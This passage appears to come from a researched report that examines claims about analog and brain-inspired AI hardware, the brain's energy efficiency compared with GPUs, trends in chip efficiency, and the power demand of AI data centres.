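Anatrix, a Chinese start-up, is turning the group's research into a product. *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the company's AX100 chip solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts. That is at most about 8 billionths of a joule per solution. The article does not state how precise the solution is. It says the chip needs no iteration, and a single step corresponds to the first row of the refinement table, so the chip may not reach the 24 bits of the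 2025 paper.

Anatrix calls the AX100 the first fully integrated chip to solve matrix equations in one step. Other researchers have put such a feedback circuit on one chip, with two 64 × 64 arrays of static memory cells, so whether the AX100 is the first depends on how one defines the category.

For AI, Anatrix tested second-order training. Ordinary training follows the slope of the error. Second-order training also uses the curvature, so it usually needs fewer steps, but each step takes more computation because it requires solving a matrix equation. The company reports that its method cut the resources needed for weight updates by 92% for a network with 2.93 million parameters and by 56% for one with 2.72 million.

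Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) credits the saving to "the method tested with the chip". Second-order training can also reduce the number of steps on digital hardware, so a fair test would run the same method on both analog and digital hardware, and with larger networks. A complete curvature matrix for 2.93 million parameters has 8.6 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it with many small matrices. Each new matrix requires writing new conductances into a crossbar, which takes time and energy and wears out the cells.

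### Machines whose physics is the model

The chips described so far carry out operations that a network designer has specified. Unconventional AI, Rao's company, instead looks for physical systems whose natural behaviour can serve as the network. Its first public demonstration, in 2026, was an image generator based on oscillators.

Coupled oscillators influence each other's timing, as pendulum clocks on the same wall do. In the standard model, the difference δ between the phases of two identical oscillators changes at the rate −2K sin δ, where K is the coupling strength. The oscillators synchronize if K is positive and end up swinging in opposite directions if it is negative. A large network can settle into many patterns, and training adjusts the couplings so that these patterns represent useful outputs, such as images.

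The circuit follows this equation without calculating anything. A digital program that simulates 1,000 oscillators, each coupled to all the others, has to evaluate about half a million sines for every small time step. But digital programs can generate images without simulating oscillators, so the circuit should be compared with the digital program that makes equally good images with the least energy.

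Shepherd (2026), in the Live Science article *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, compares the technology with existing image generators like Stable Diffusion and says it "could" achieve this saving. Measuring the saving would require running both systems at the same image size and quality, and counting all the electricity used between the user's request and the finished picture.

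Extropic, another American start-up, makes circuits that produce random bits from the thermal noise in their transistors, whereas a digital chip has to calculate random numbers with many logic operations. In Extropic's circuits, each bit's chance of being 1 depends on its neighbours. If a bit's total input is x, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50% for an input of 0 and 88% for an input of 2. As the circuit repeatedly updates its bits, some patterns appear more often than others, and training adjusts the connections until the frequent patterns resemble the training data.

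In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Extropic's researchers analyzed a proposed system and estimated that it could match a graphics processor on a simple image test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The system's sampler outputs zeros and ones, so even if the estimate is right, it isn't evidence that AI needs continuous values.

### Weights that fit only one device

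Digital chips of the same type give the same results, so a company can train a model once and run exact copies of it on thousands of chips. The copies can also learn from different data and pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, considered giving up these advantages to use analog hardware. If each device learns to use its own components, including their irregularities, it can be cheap to make and run on very little power. But its weights are of little use to any other device, and what it has learned is lost when it breaks. Hinton called this mortal computation.

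Suppose a network needs a weight of 1, and a device delivers 10% more than the value written into it. Training on that device will lead to a written value of 0.91. If an engineer copies 0.91 to a second device that delivers 10% less than the written value, the resulting weight is 0.82. Writing 1 to the second device, without correcting for the first device's error, would have given 0.9, which is closer to the weight the network needs.

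The experiments suggest that small networks don't always need training on the analog system that will run them, although Ulmann and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on that system and recalibrated if its weights drift. Kalinin and colleagues trained their networks entirely on the digital twin and copied the weights to the optical machine without further adjustment, and their results matched on 99.8% of the pictures. IBM reports that its 64-core chip no longer needs retuning for each application. Noise-tolerant training can also produce weights that work reasonably well on any device, but such a network doesn't exploit the quirks of its hardware, so it loses some of the benefit Hinton had in mind.

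Fitting a network to one device would be easier if the device could train itself. Backpropagation, the usual training method, sends error signals backwards through the network, and mismatched analog parts distort them. In equilibrium propagation, the same circuit settles twice, first with its outputs free and then with a weak force nudging them towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states, so no error signal has to travel through the circuit. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the device's irregularities affect both runs alike and do not prevent reliable training.

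### What the large claims compare

The largest claimed advantages differ in what they measure and what they take as the digital baseline:

| Machine | Claimed advantage | Digital baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's optical computer | Over 100 times the energy efficiency | Leading graphics processors at 8 bits | Projection for a much larger machine |
| Peking solver | 1,000 times the throughput, 100 times the energy efficiency | Digital processors at 32 bits, with throughput per core for graphics processors | Projection from measured circuit speeds |
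| Peking factorisation chip | Up to 12 times the speed, over 200 times the energy efficiency | Advanced digital processors | The research team's results |
| AX100 | 20 to 207 times the throughput, 28 to 61 times the energy efficiency | A specialised digital chip and graphics processors | The company's evaluation for 128 × 128 matrices |
| Unconventional AI's oscillators | 1,000 times the energy efficiency | Existing image generators | What the technology could achieve |
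| Extropic's sampler | 10,000 times less energy | A graphics processor on a simple image test | Calculation |

The Peking solver is an example of how such a figure is calculated. From the circuit speeds they measured, Zuo and colleagues calculate that for a 128 × 128 matrix the solver would have about ten times the throughput of the digital processors and three to five times their energy efficiency. These estimates include the converters but assume 32 × 32 solving arrays, which have sixteen times as many cells as those in the experiment. Arrays large enough to hold the whole matrix would add roughly another factor of ten, and faster amplifiers a factor of four. Peking University (2025) therefore said that the thousandfold speed depended on "future improvements".

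The thousandfold figure also compares the solver with a single core of an H100, which has nearly 17,000 cores. A graphics processor can't spread one small equation over all of them efficiently, but a base station with thousands of equations to solve could use them in parallel. This doesn't affect the energy comparison, because using more cores leaves the energy per operation about the same. Zuo and colleagues do not count writing the matrix into the cells, which would matter when the matrix changes often.

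The parts of an AI system that stay digital limit how much energy analog computing can save, just as memory limits the gain from more efficient arithmetic. To cut the whole system's energy use a thousandfold, everything that stays digital, including the converters' control logic, memory and communication, may use at most 0.1% of the energy the original system used. None of the measured machines comes close to this on a complete AI task.

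### The companies' record

Investors have nevertheless put large sums into the field. 量子位's *让矩阵归模拟，让逻辑归数字！这家中国团队重新定义了计算机* (2026), a promotional article about Anatrix, reports that Unconventional AI's seed round valued the company at nearly $4.5 billion. It also lists $50 million for Normal Computing, which works on thermodynamic hardware, and more than $100 million for EnCharge AI, which makes in-memory chips. According to the article, most of these companies accept low precision and look for uses where it is sufficient, while Anatrix is pursuing high precision first. The Peking experiments suggest that high precision will bring back much of the digital machinery.

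Analog AI chips have been hard to sell. Mythic, a Texas company that stores weights as electric charge in flash memory, had working hardware and had raised about $160 million when it ran out of money in late 2022. Investors rescued it with $13 million the following year, and it raised another $125 million in December 2025. Lightmatter succeeded in the laboratory but has built its business mainly on optical links that carry data between digital chips. Anatrix's AX100 completed tape-out, the step in which a finished design goes to the factory, only in October 2026.

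## The human brain as a comparison

No analog chip has yet shown a thousandfold saving on a complete AI task, so defenders of claim 4 often point to the human brain instead. The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than 3% of what one H100 draws, and some estimates are as low as 10 or 12 watts. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known.

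The brain proves that general intelligence is possible at that power, so no law of physics requires a power station's output to achieve it. The brain is also evidence against claim 2, because its tissue is warm and noisy, so people think without exact real numbers. But the brain doesn't prove that transistors can be as efficient as neurons, or that a machine has to be analog to run on so little power.

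### How precisely a synapse stores its strength

A neuron sends signals as electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where a spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, much like a weight in an artificial network.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how finely the brain can set the strength of a synapse. They used electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Many synapses in this region sit on small bulges called spines, and a larger spine goes with a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals,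 so any difference in spine size shows how imprecisely the brain sets that size.

In 17 such pairs, the two spines were nearly identical. The standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3% of the average volume, while the largest spines in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which requires the larger to be about 17% bigger. Since 1.17 to the 26th power is about 60, the range fits 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits, which is close to the 4.5 bits per number used by NVIDIA's NVFP4 format.

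The result depends on how often the observer is allowed to be wrong. If neighbouring sizes must be four standard deviations apart, which makes mistakes rare, only about 14 sizes fit, or 3.8 bits. However, errors in measuring the spines may have made their sizes seem less precise than they are.

Learning may also not account for all of the variation in synapse size. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* examined synapses between neurons of one type in the visual cortex of a mouse and found that their size is well described as the sum of a two-valued part and a continuous part. When several synapses connect the same two neurons, their two-valued parts are highly correlated but their continuous parts are not. The continuous part may therefore be mostly random fluctuation, which would leave the brain little more than one bit per synapse for learning at these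 connections.

Reading a synapse is much less precise than storing its strength, because many spikes release no chemicals at all. If a spike succeeds with probability p, the number of spikes n over which a synapse has to average to get the relative error down to 8.3% is

n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²).

This gives 1,306 spikes for p = 0.1, or almost 22 minutes at one spike per second, and 145 spikes for p = 0.5, or about two and a half minutes. Bartol and colleagues propose that chemical processes inside the spine do this averaging. The brain works even though a single spike conveys far less than 4.7 bits about the strength of the synapse it passes through.

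### How much computation would match the brain

To compare the brain's efficiency with a chip's, one needs an estimate of how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and considered four methods:

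- **Mechanistic:** estimate the FLOP needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what people can do.
- **Functional:** take a part of the brain whose work artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain.
- **Limit:** divide the brain's power by the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
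- **Communication:** start from how much information the parts of the brain exchange. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, and modelling the effect of one spike at one synapse might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the three low figures gives the bottom of the range, and multiplying the three high ones gives the top. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

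These numbers are very uncertain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped their connections in 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also stresses that he estimates how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. A better algorithm than the brain's might need less.

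Dividing his range by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The table compares this with the H100 and with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for CMOS:

| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if 10¹³ FLOP per second match it | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| H100, FP8 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Brain, if 10¹⁵ FLOP per second match it | 5 × 10¹³ |
| CMOS limit, converted to FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
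| CMOS limit, FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Brain, if 10¹⁷ FLOP per second match it | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the H100 is nearly three times as energy-efficient as the brain. At his middle figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain is about 36 times as efficient as the H100 but still below the estimated CMOS limit. Conventional digital chips would be unable to catch up only if the true figure is near the top of the range. A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second, so it would match the brain's arithmetic speed if the middle figure is right.

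A single H100 doesn't have enough memory, though. Storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each takes 59 terabytes, which would fill more than 700 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are sufficient, and warns against drawing conclusions about particular computers from his FLOP estimates alone.

### The energy of learning

A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 2 gigawatt-hours, or 560 times as much as the brain. This estimate excludes cooling, the rest of the data centre and DeepSeek's earlier experiments. Later frontier models have probably needed more energy.

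The comparison favors the brain in some ways. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the 3.5 megawatt-hours don't include the energy used in that process. A brain also can't learn without a body, and a whole person uses about 100 watts. Most importantly, every person has to learn separately, while a company can copy a trained model without limit. Divided among a million users, the energy used to train DeepSeek-V3 comes to about 2 kilowatt-hours each, although running the model takes energy too.

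In other respects the comparison favors the machine. A 20-year-old can do many physical and social tasks that a language model can't, and people often learn from far fewer examples. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, while someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. So current training methods use much more energy than the brain does to learn, but this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

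### Is the brain near a physical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for a computer of its size. If so, AI hardware could not improve much beyond the brain's efficiency. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware that matched it could keep improving for about two decades at current rates, and an AI that improved its own hardware might make that progress much faster. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell uses his estimate to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will improve itself suddenly and catastrophically.

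Cannell calculates that sending signals through the brain's wiring takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He assumes that each synapse performs an analog multiplication with about 8 bits of precision, which needs roughly 100,000 charge carriers to keep noise low enough. That adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. If the brain spends its 20 watts on 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second, each signal takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joule. That is about six times the capacitor bound for 8 bits at body temperature, in line with Cannell's claim. But it is almost 600 times the bound for the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured, and with 10¹⁴ signals per second it would be almost 6,000 times. Cannell knows of the measurements near 5 bits but chose 8, partly because artificial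 networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and partly because the most precise synapses would dominate the energy use.

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics does not require multiplication to be analog. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's analog version takes about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and one can recover the energy used to set it in motion.

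Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat, and conceded that he should say so more consistently. He considers reversible computers too slow, bulky and sensitive to noise to matter soon.

With that qualification, the two sides are mostly describing different limits. The brain is very inefficient compared with Landauer's limit. If 10¹⁵ signals per second each erase 5 bits, the brain uses more than a million times the minimum energy. The physicists Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's project took a similar view. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) reports that Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its axon. The brain may be close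 to the limit for conventional hardware, but only if its synapses are more precise than the measurements suggest.

It is also unclear how much the answer matters for general AI. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one commenter pointed out that if a machine with a person's abilities used a thousand times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replied that the world generates less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million such machines. Poor efficiency would then limit how many could run at once without preventing anyone from building the first.

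### Scaling up from a simulated brain

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a much stronger conclusion. They argue that an AI more intelligent than people would need far more electricity than any country can supply, at least on present-day chips. They calculate its power as

E = E_brain × f × G × s,

where E_brain is 12 watts, f is how many times more efficient the brain is than a computer, G is the number of human brains the AI has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set s to 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

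The result depends almost entirely on f. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons required 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would require 2.7 gigawatts, and the simulation would still run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Correcting for the speed, they get f = 2.7 × 10¹³. With G = 1, the AI would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. With G = 8 billion, to match all of humanity, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts.

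Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, not the printed 9 × 10⁸, so f should be 6.75 × 10¹². The corrected result is four times smaller but still far beyond any power grid.

A more serious problem is that f measures what it takes to simulate a brain's biology, which may have little to do with what it takes to match its abilities. Stiefel and Coggan themselves mention that software beat the world chess champion in 1997. It did so without simulating the champion's neurons, which the computers of the time could not have done.

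They anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation, because single neurons do complex processing that simplified models miss. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. That saving would bring the power needed for their single-brain case below the generating capacity of the United States, and to about a fifth of it with the arithmetic corrected.

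Landauer's principle makes it unlikely that the brain does as much computation as the simulation. At the computer's stated speed, the scaled-up simulation performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP for each second of brain activity. If each FLOP erased only one bit, a brain that did as much irreversible computation would give off more than 1,200 watts. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such bounds help to counter the view that matching the brain takes very detailed biophysical simulation. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues repeated the superintelligence estimate in 2026 without addressing this argument.

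### Where the efficiency comes from

The brain is only partly analog. Voltages add up continuously in a neuron's branches, but the neuron sends an all-or-nothing spike only if its voltage crosses a threshold. This threshold restores the signal much as a digital gate does. The combination resembles the mixed design that Sarpeshkar recommended.

At about 5 bits of precision, adding signals as currents should take less energy than digital logic. But Murmann expected a gain of only five to ten times from analog circuits in standard CMOS, and the brain probably saves more energy by storing its memory where it is used. Cannell calculates that a graphics processor would use about 3,000 joules to read 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths once from memory three centimetres away. Reading them 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power. In the brain, each connection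 strength stays in its synapse and only the neurons' outputs travel. There are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connection strengths. A data centre narrows the gap by reading the strengths once for many users.

According to Chiel and colleagues, neurons in the brain areas involved in learning and decisions are also mostly silent, and each receives input from only about 10,000 of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. By contrast, a conventional chip that multiplies a full table of weights does four times as much work when the number of artificial neurons in each layer doubles.

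Slow operation saves power in a more direct way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. Cannell estimates that a machine built like the brain would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. Running slowly also makes it easier to use weak signals. The brain's signals are about 70 millivolts, a tenth of a typical chip's supply voltage, so charging a given wire takes a hundredth of the energy.

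Digital designers can use all of these methods to some extent. They can put memory next to the arithmetic units and run circuits more slowly at lower voltages. Some language models already use only 3 billion of their 32 billion parameters for each token, and Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip, communicates through spikes as neurons do. The effects of these features are hard to separate in a living brain, but the estimates suggest that most of its efficiency comes from sparse activity, slow speed and memory beside computation, and that analog signals contribute less.

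## Records of power use and chip efficiency

Chip efficiency has improved more slowly since about 2000, but leading AI chips still gain roughly 40% a year in operations per joule. If claim 3 were right that digital machines are close to an energy limit, each new chip should barely improve on the last. Total power use is still rising because companies install chips faster than the chips improve. So far, these companies have run short of grid connections and memory chips, and more construction can relieve both shortages.

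### Koomey's law

*Why we can expect ever more amazing mobile computing devices* (Koomey, 2010) reported that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a 76-fold gain per decade. This trend is now known as Koomey's law. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that when Koomey later analyzed the years after 2000 separately, he found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years, a 14-fold gain per decade.

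Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, in which manufacturers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. If a new generation reduces both the capacitance (C) and the voltage (V) by 30%, the energy of a signal, CV², falls to 0.7³, or 34% of its old value. If the voltage has to stay the same, the energy falls only to 70%.

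The slowdown also shows that past trends can be a poor guide to future limits. By 1999, efficiency had been doubling every 1.6 years for half a century, and nothing in those figures showed that the pace was about to drop.

For AI chips, the best-known series comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives 40% a year. (It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, but that would mean only 29% a year.)

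Epoch AI takes the speed and power of each chip from its datasheet, so these figures are ratings rather than measurements. A chip that often waits for data does less work per joule than its rating implies.

### Where the gains came from

The datasheets of four NVIDIA chips make it possible to separate some of the causes. All the speeds below are ratings without sparsity.

| Chip and year | Format | Trillion operations per second | Maximum power | Operations per joule |
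|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | FP32 | 10.6 | 300 W | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| P100, 2016 | FP16 | 21.2 | 300 W | 7.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| V100, 2017 | FP32 | 15.7 | 300 W | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| V100, 2017 | FP16, matrix units | 125 | 300 W | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| H100, 2022 | FP16, matrix units | 989 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| B200, 2024 | FP16, matrix units | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| B200, 2024 | FP4, matrix units | 9,000 | 1,000 W | 9.0 × 10¹² |

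The P100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet and the V100 figures from NVIDIA (2019). For the B200, the researcher Lockwood lists speeds with and without sparsity. His sparse figures match the totals for eight chips in NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*.

Efficiency increased about 255-fold from the first row to the last, or eight doublings in eight years. Shorter formats account for a factor of 8, because the P100 does twice as many operations in FP16 as in FP32, and the B200 does four times as many in FP4 as in FP16.

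Matrix units account for another factor of 4. In FP16 the V100 is 5.9 times as fast as the P100 at the same power, but in FP32, where neither chip uses matrix units, it is only 1.5 times as fast. The remaining factor of 8 comes from better transistors and all other design improvements.

Among chips with matrix units, efficiency at FP16 rose 5.4-fold from the V100 to the B200, or about 27% a year. The rate was 28% a year up to the H100 and 26% after it. Starting from the P100 instead gives an average of 54% a year, because that period includes the one-time jump to matrix units. A long-run average can therefore overstate the current pace.

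Matrix units save energy by spreading the overhead of an instruction over more arithmetic. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, NVIDIA's chief scientist William Dally (2026) gives figures for an older manufacturing process. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while the one multiplication and one addition it performs take 1.5, so 95% of the energy is overhead. A matrix instruction has the same 30 picojoules of overhead but performs 128 operations, which together take 110 picojoules. The total energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

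Dally also has a breakdown of his own, which covers a longer period. According to Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, the speed of a single NVIDIA chip increased 5,000-fold between the K20X of 2012 and the B200:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Larger chip area | 2 |

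The factors in this table account for the gain in speed better than the gain in energy efficiency. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, about half the product of the first four factors. Sparsity accounts for half of that gain, and it helps only if the network can do without half of its weights.

Dally credits number formats with more of the gain than the datasheets suggest because he assumes, as Ho and colleagues do, that halving the bits cuts a multiplier's energy to a quarter. In actual chips, each halving has brought a smaller gain. Tirumala and Wong (2024) show that multiplications per clock cycle on a B200-generation chip double from 16 bits to 8 and double again from 8 to 4. The datasheet comparison also counts some of the gain that Dally assigns to formats under matrix units, since those units were the first to include large numbers of 16-bit multipliers, so the share credited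 to each cause depends partly on how the gains are classified.

By Dally's count, manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3 in twelve years, or less than 10% a year. The spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters most, shrank a little less than threefold. The nanometre figures in the process names fell sevenfold, from 28 to 4, but Dally calls those numbers "a little bit made up".

Changes in number format can also make a new chip look better than it is. NVIDIA advertises its Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that figure fits only if NVIDIA compared 4-bit operations on the Blackwell Ultra with 8-bit operations on the H100, which has no 4-bit units.

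Memory bandwidth improved much more slowly than arithmetic. The P100 can read 732 gigabytes per second and the B200 8,000, a 3.3-fold gain per watt of maximum power. Shorter number formats also help, because a weight that took 32 bits in FP32 takes 4.5 in NVFP4. Together these changes let the B200 read 23 times as many weights per joule as the P100, compared with the 255-fold gain in arithmetic. Generating text for one user depends mainly on reading weights, so it has benefited far less than the headline figures imply.

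Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index used for agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

### Which gains can be repeated

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are left before reaching 1 bit. With the scale factors of NVFP4, a 1-bit format would need 1.5 bits per number instead of 4.5. That is a threefold saving at most, and networks may not work at such low precision.

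Epoch AI writes in its chip overview that number formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Dally disagrees in his 2026 talk, although he expects the step after FP4 to be harder than earlier ones. He points to arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes and can bring the average below one bit per number. This reduces the energy used to store and move numbers, but a chip would still have to decode them before multiplying them.

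Matrix instructions can offer little further gain in efficiency. Dally puts their overhead on current chips at 11%, so removing all of it would make the chips about 12% more efficient. Sparsity has also already provided its factor of 2, and a larger chip does more work but uses no less energy per operation. Dettmers bases his forecast on one-time gains like these running out.

Manufacturers can keep improving transistors, but slowly. Frank and Edwards see room for only about an eightfold reduction in the energy of a conventional logic signal, and Dally expects diminishing returns from new manufacturing processes.

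Specialised digital circuits still have considerable room to become more efficient. Dally's 2024 slides describe an NVIDIA prototype that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about ten times the B200's rating. It does so at 0.46 volts, less than half its maximum voltage, with half of its inputs equal to zero. The prototype measures 0.15 square millimetres, far too small to hold a large language model, so the figure leaves out most of the data movement that such a model needs.

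Software can improve efficiency without changing the hardware. When the H100 was new, NVIDIA's engineers had about a week to prepare it for MLPerf, an independent set of speed tests. Six months later, with better code, the same chip ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast, according to Dally. Datasheets don't show this gain, and engineers can look for similar ones on each new chip and kind of network.

### Total computation and total power

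By Dally's account, the computation used to train a leading model grew about 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2024. A single chip became 5,000 times as fast, and developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by using more chips at once. Chips became only 1,250 times as energy-efficient, so a training run in 2024 needed roughly 8,000 times as much energy as one in 2012, assuming the chips ran equally close to their rated performance in both years.

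Growth has been even faster recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s working at their full FP16 rating, this run would use about 100 gigawatt-hours, about 50 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

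Individual data centres have grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, the largest had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 by May 2026. *Trends in AI* puts the current largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million and says that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computation per watt at the largest sites rose by about 43% a year. That agrees with the 40% for individual chips, but it is not an independent check if both figures rely on the same chip ratings.

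AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. At full capacity they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, but actual use is lower because sites rarely draw their maximum. About 40% of the power in an AI data centre goes to the GPUs, and the rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment.

Efficiency gains once offset nearly all the growth in demand for computing, but they no longer do. Human Progress, quoting the newsletter *Sustainability by numbers*, reports that computation in the world's data centres increased by more than 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use increased by 6%. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) finds that the power needs of AI data centres have roughly doubled every year.

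According to Epoch AI's chip overview, computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on AI chips adds about as much power demand as before. Power use has therefore grown with spending, which has risen sharply.

### Grid connections and physical limits

AI companies run short of power. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck, which companies get around by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days.

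A missing grid connection does not make any computation impossible, and a company can solve the problem with money, time or a different location. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs, so companies that can buy the chips can usually pay extra for power. A minimum energy per operation would apply even at a site with its own turbines.

Data centres' power use also affects other people. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed gas turbines. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres, while some industry observers blamed the grid operator's forecasts.

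Part of the power shortage exists only at certain hours, because a grid needs enough capacity for peak demand and has some to spare the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that US grids could find 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at times of peak demand, the equivalent of switching off for 22 hours a year. Data centre operators have rarely done this so far, partly because interrupting a large training run is technically difficult.

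Power was not clearly the tightest constraint either. According to Epoch AI's chip overview, AI chip production in late 2025 perhaps depended most on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Even where power is available, a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, out of more than 9 planned by 2029.

Power shortages have so far affected where companies build, how quickly they build and the pollution that results, but they have not stopped the largest sites from doubling their power every ten months.

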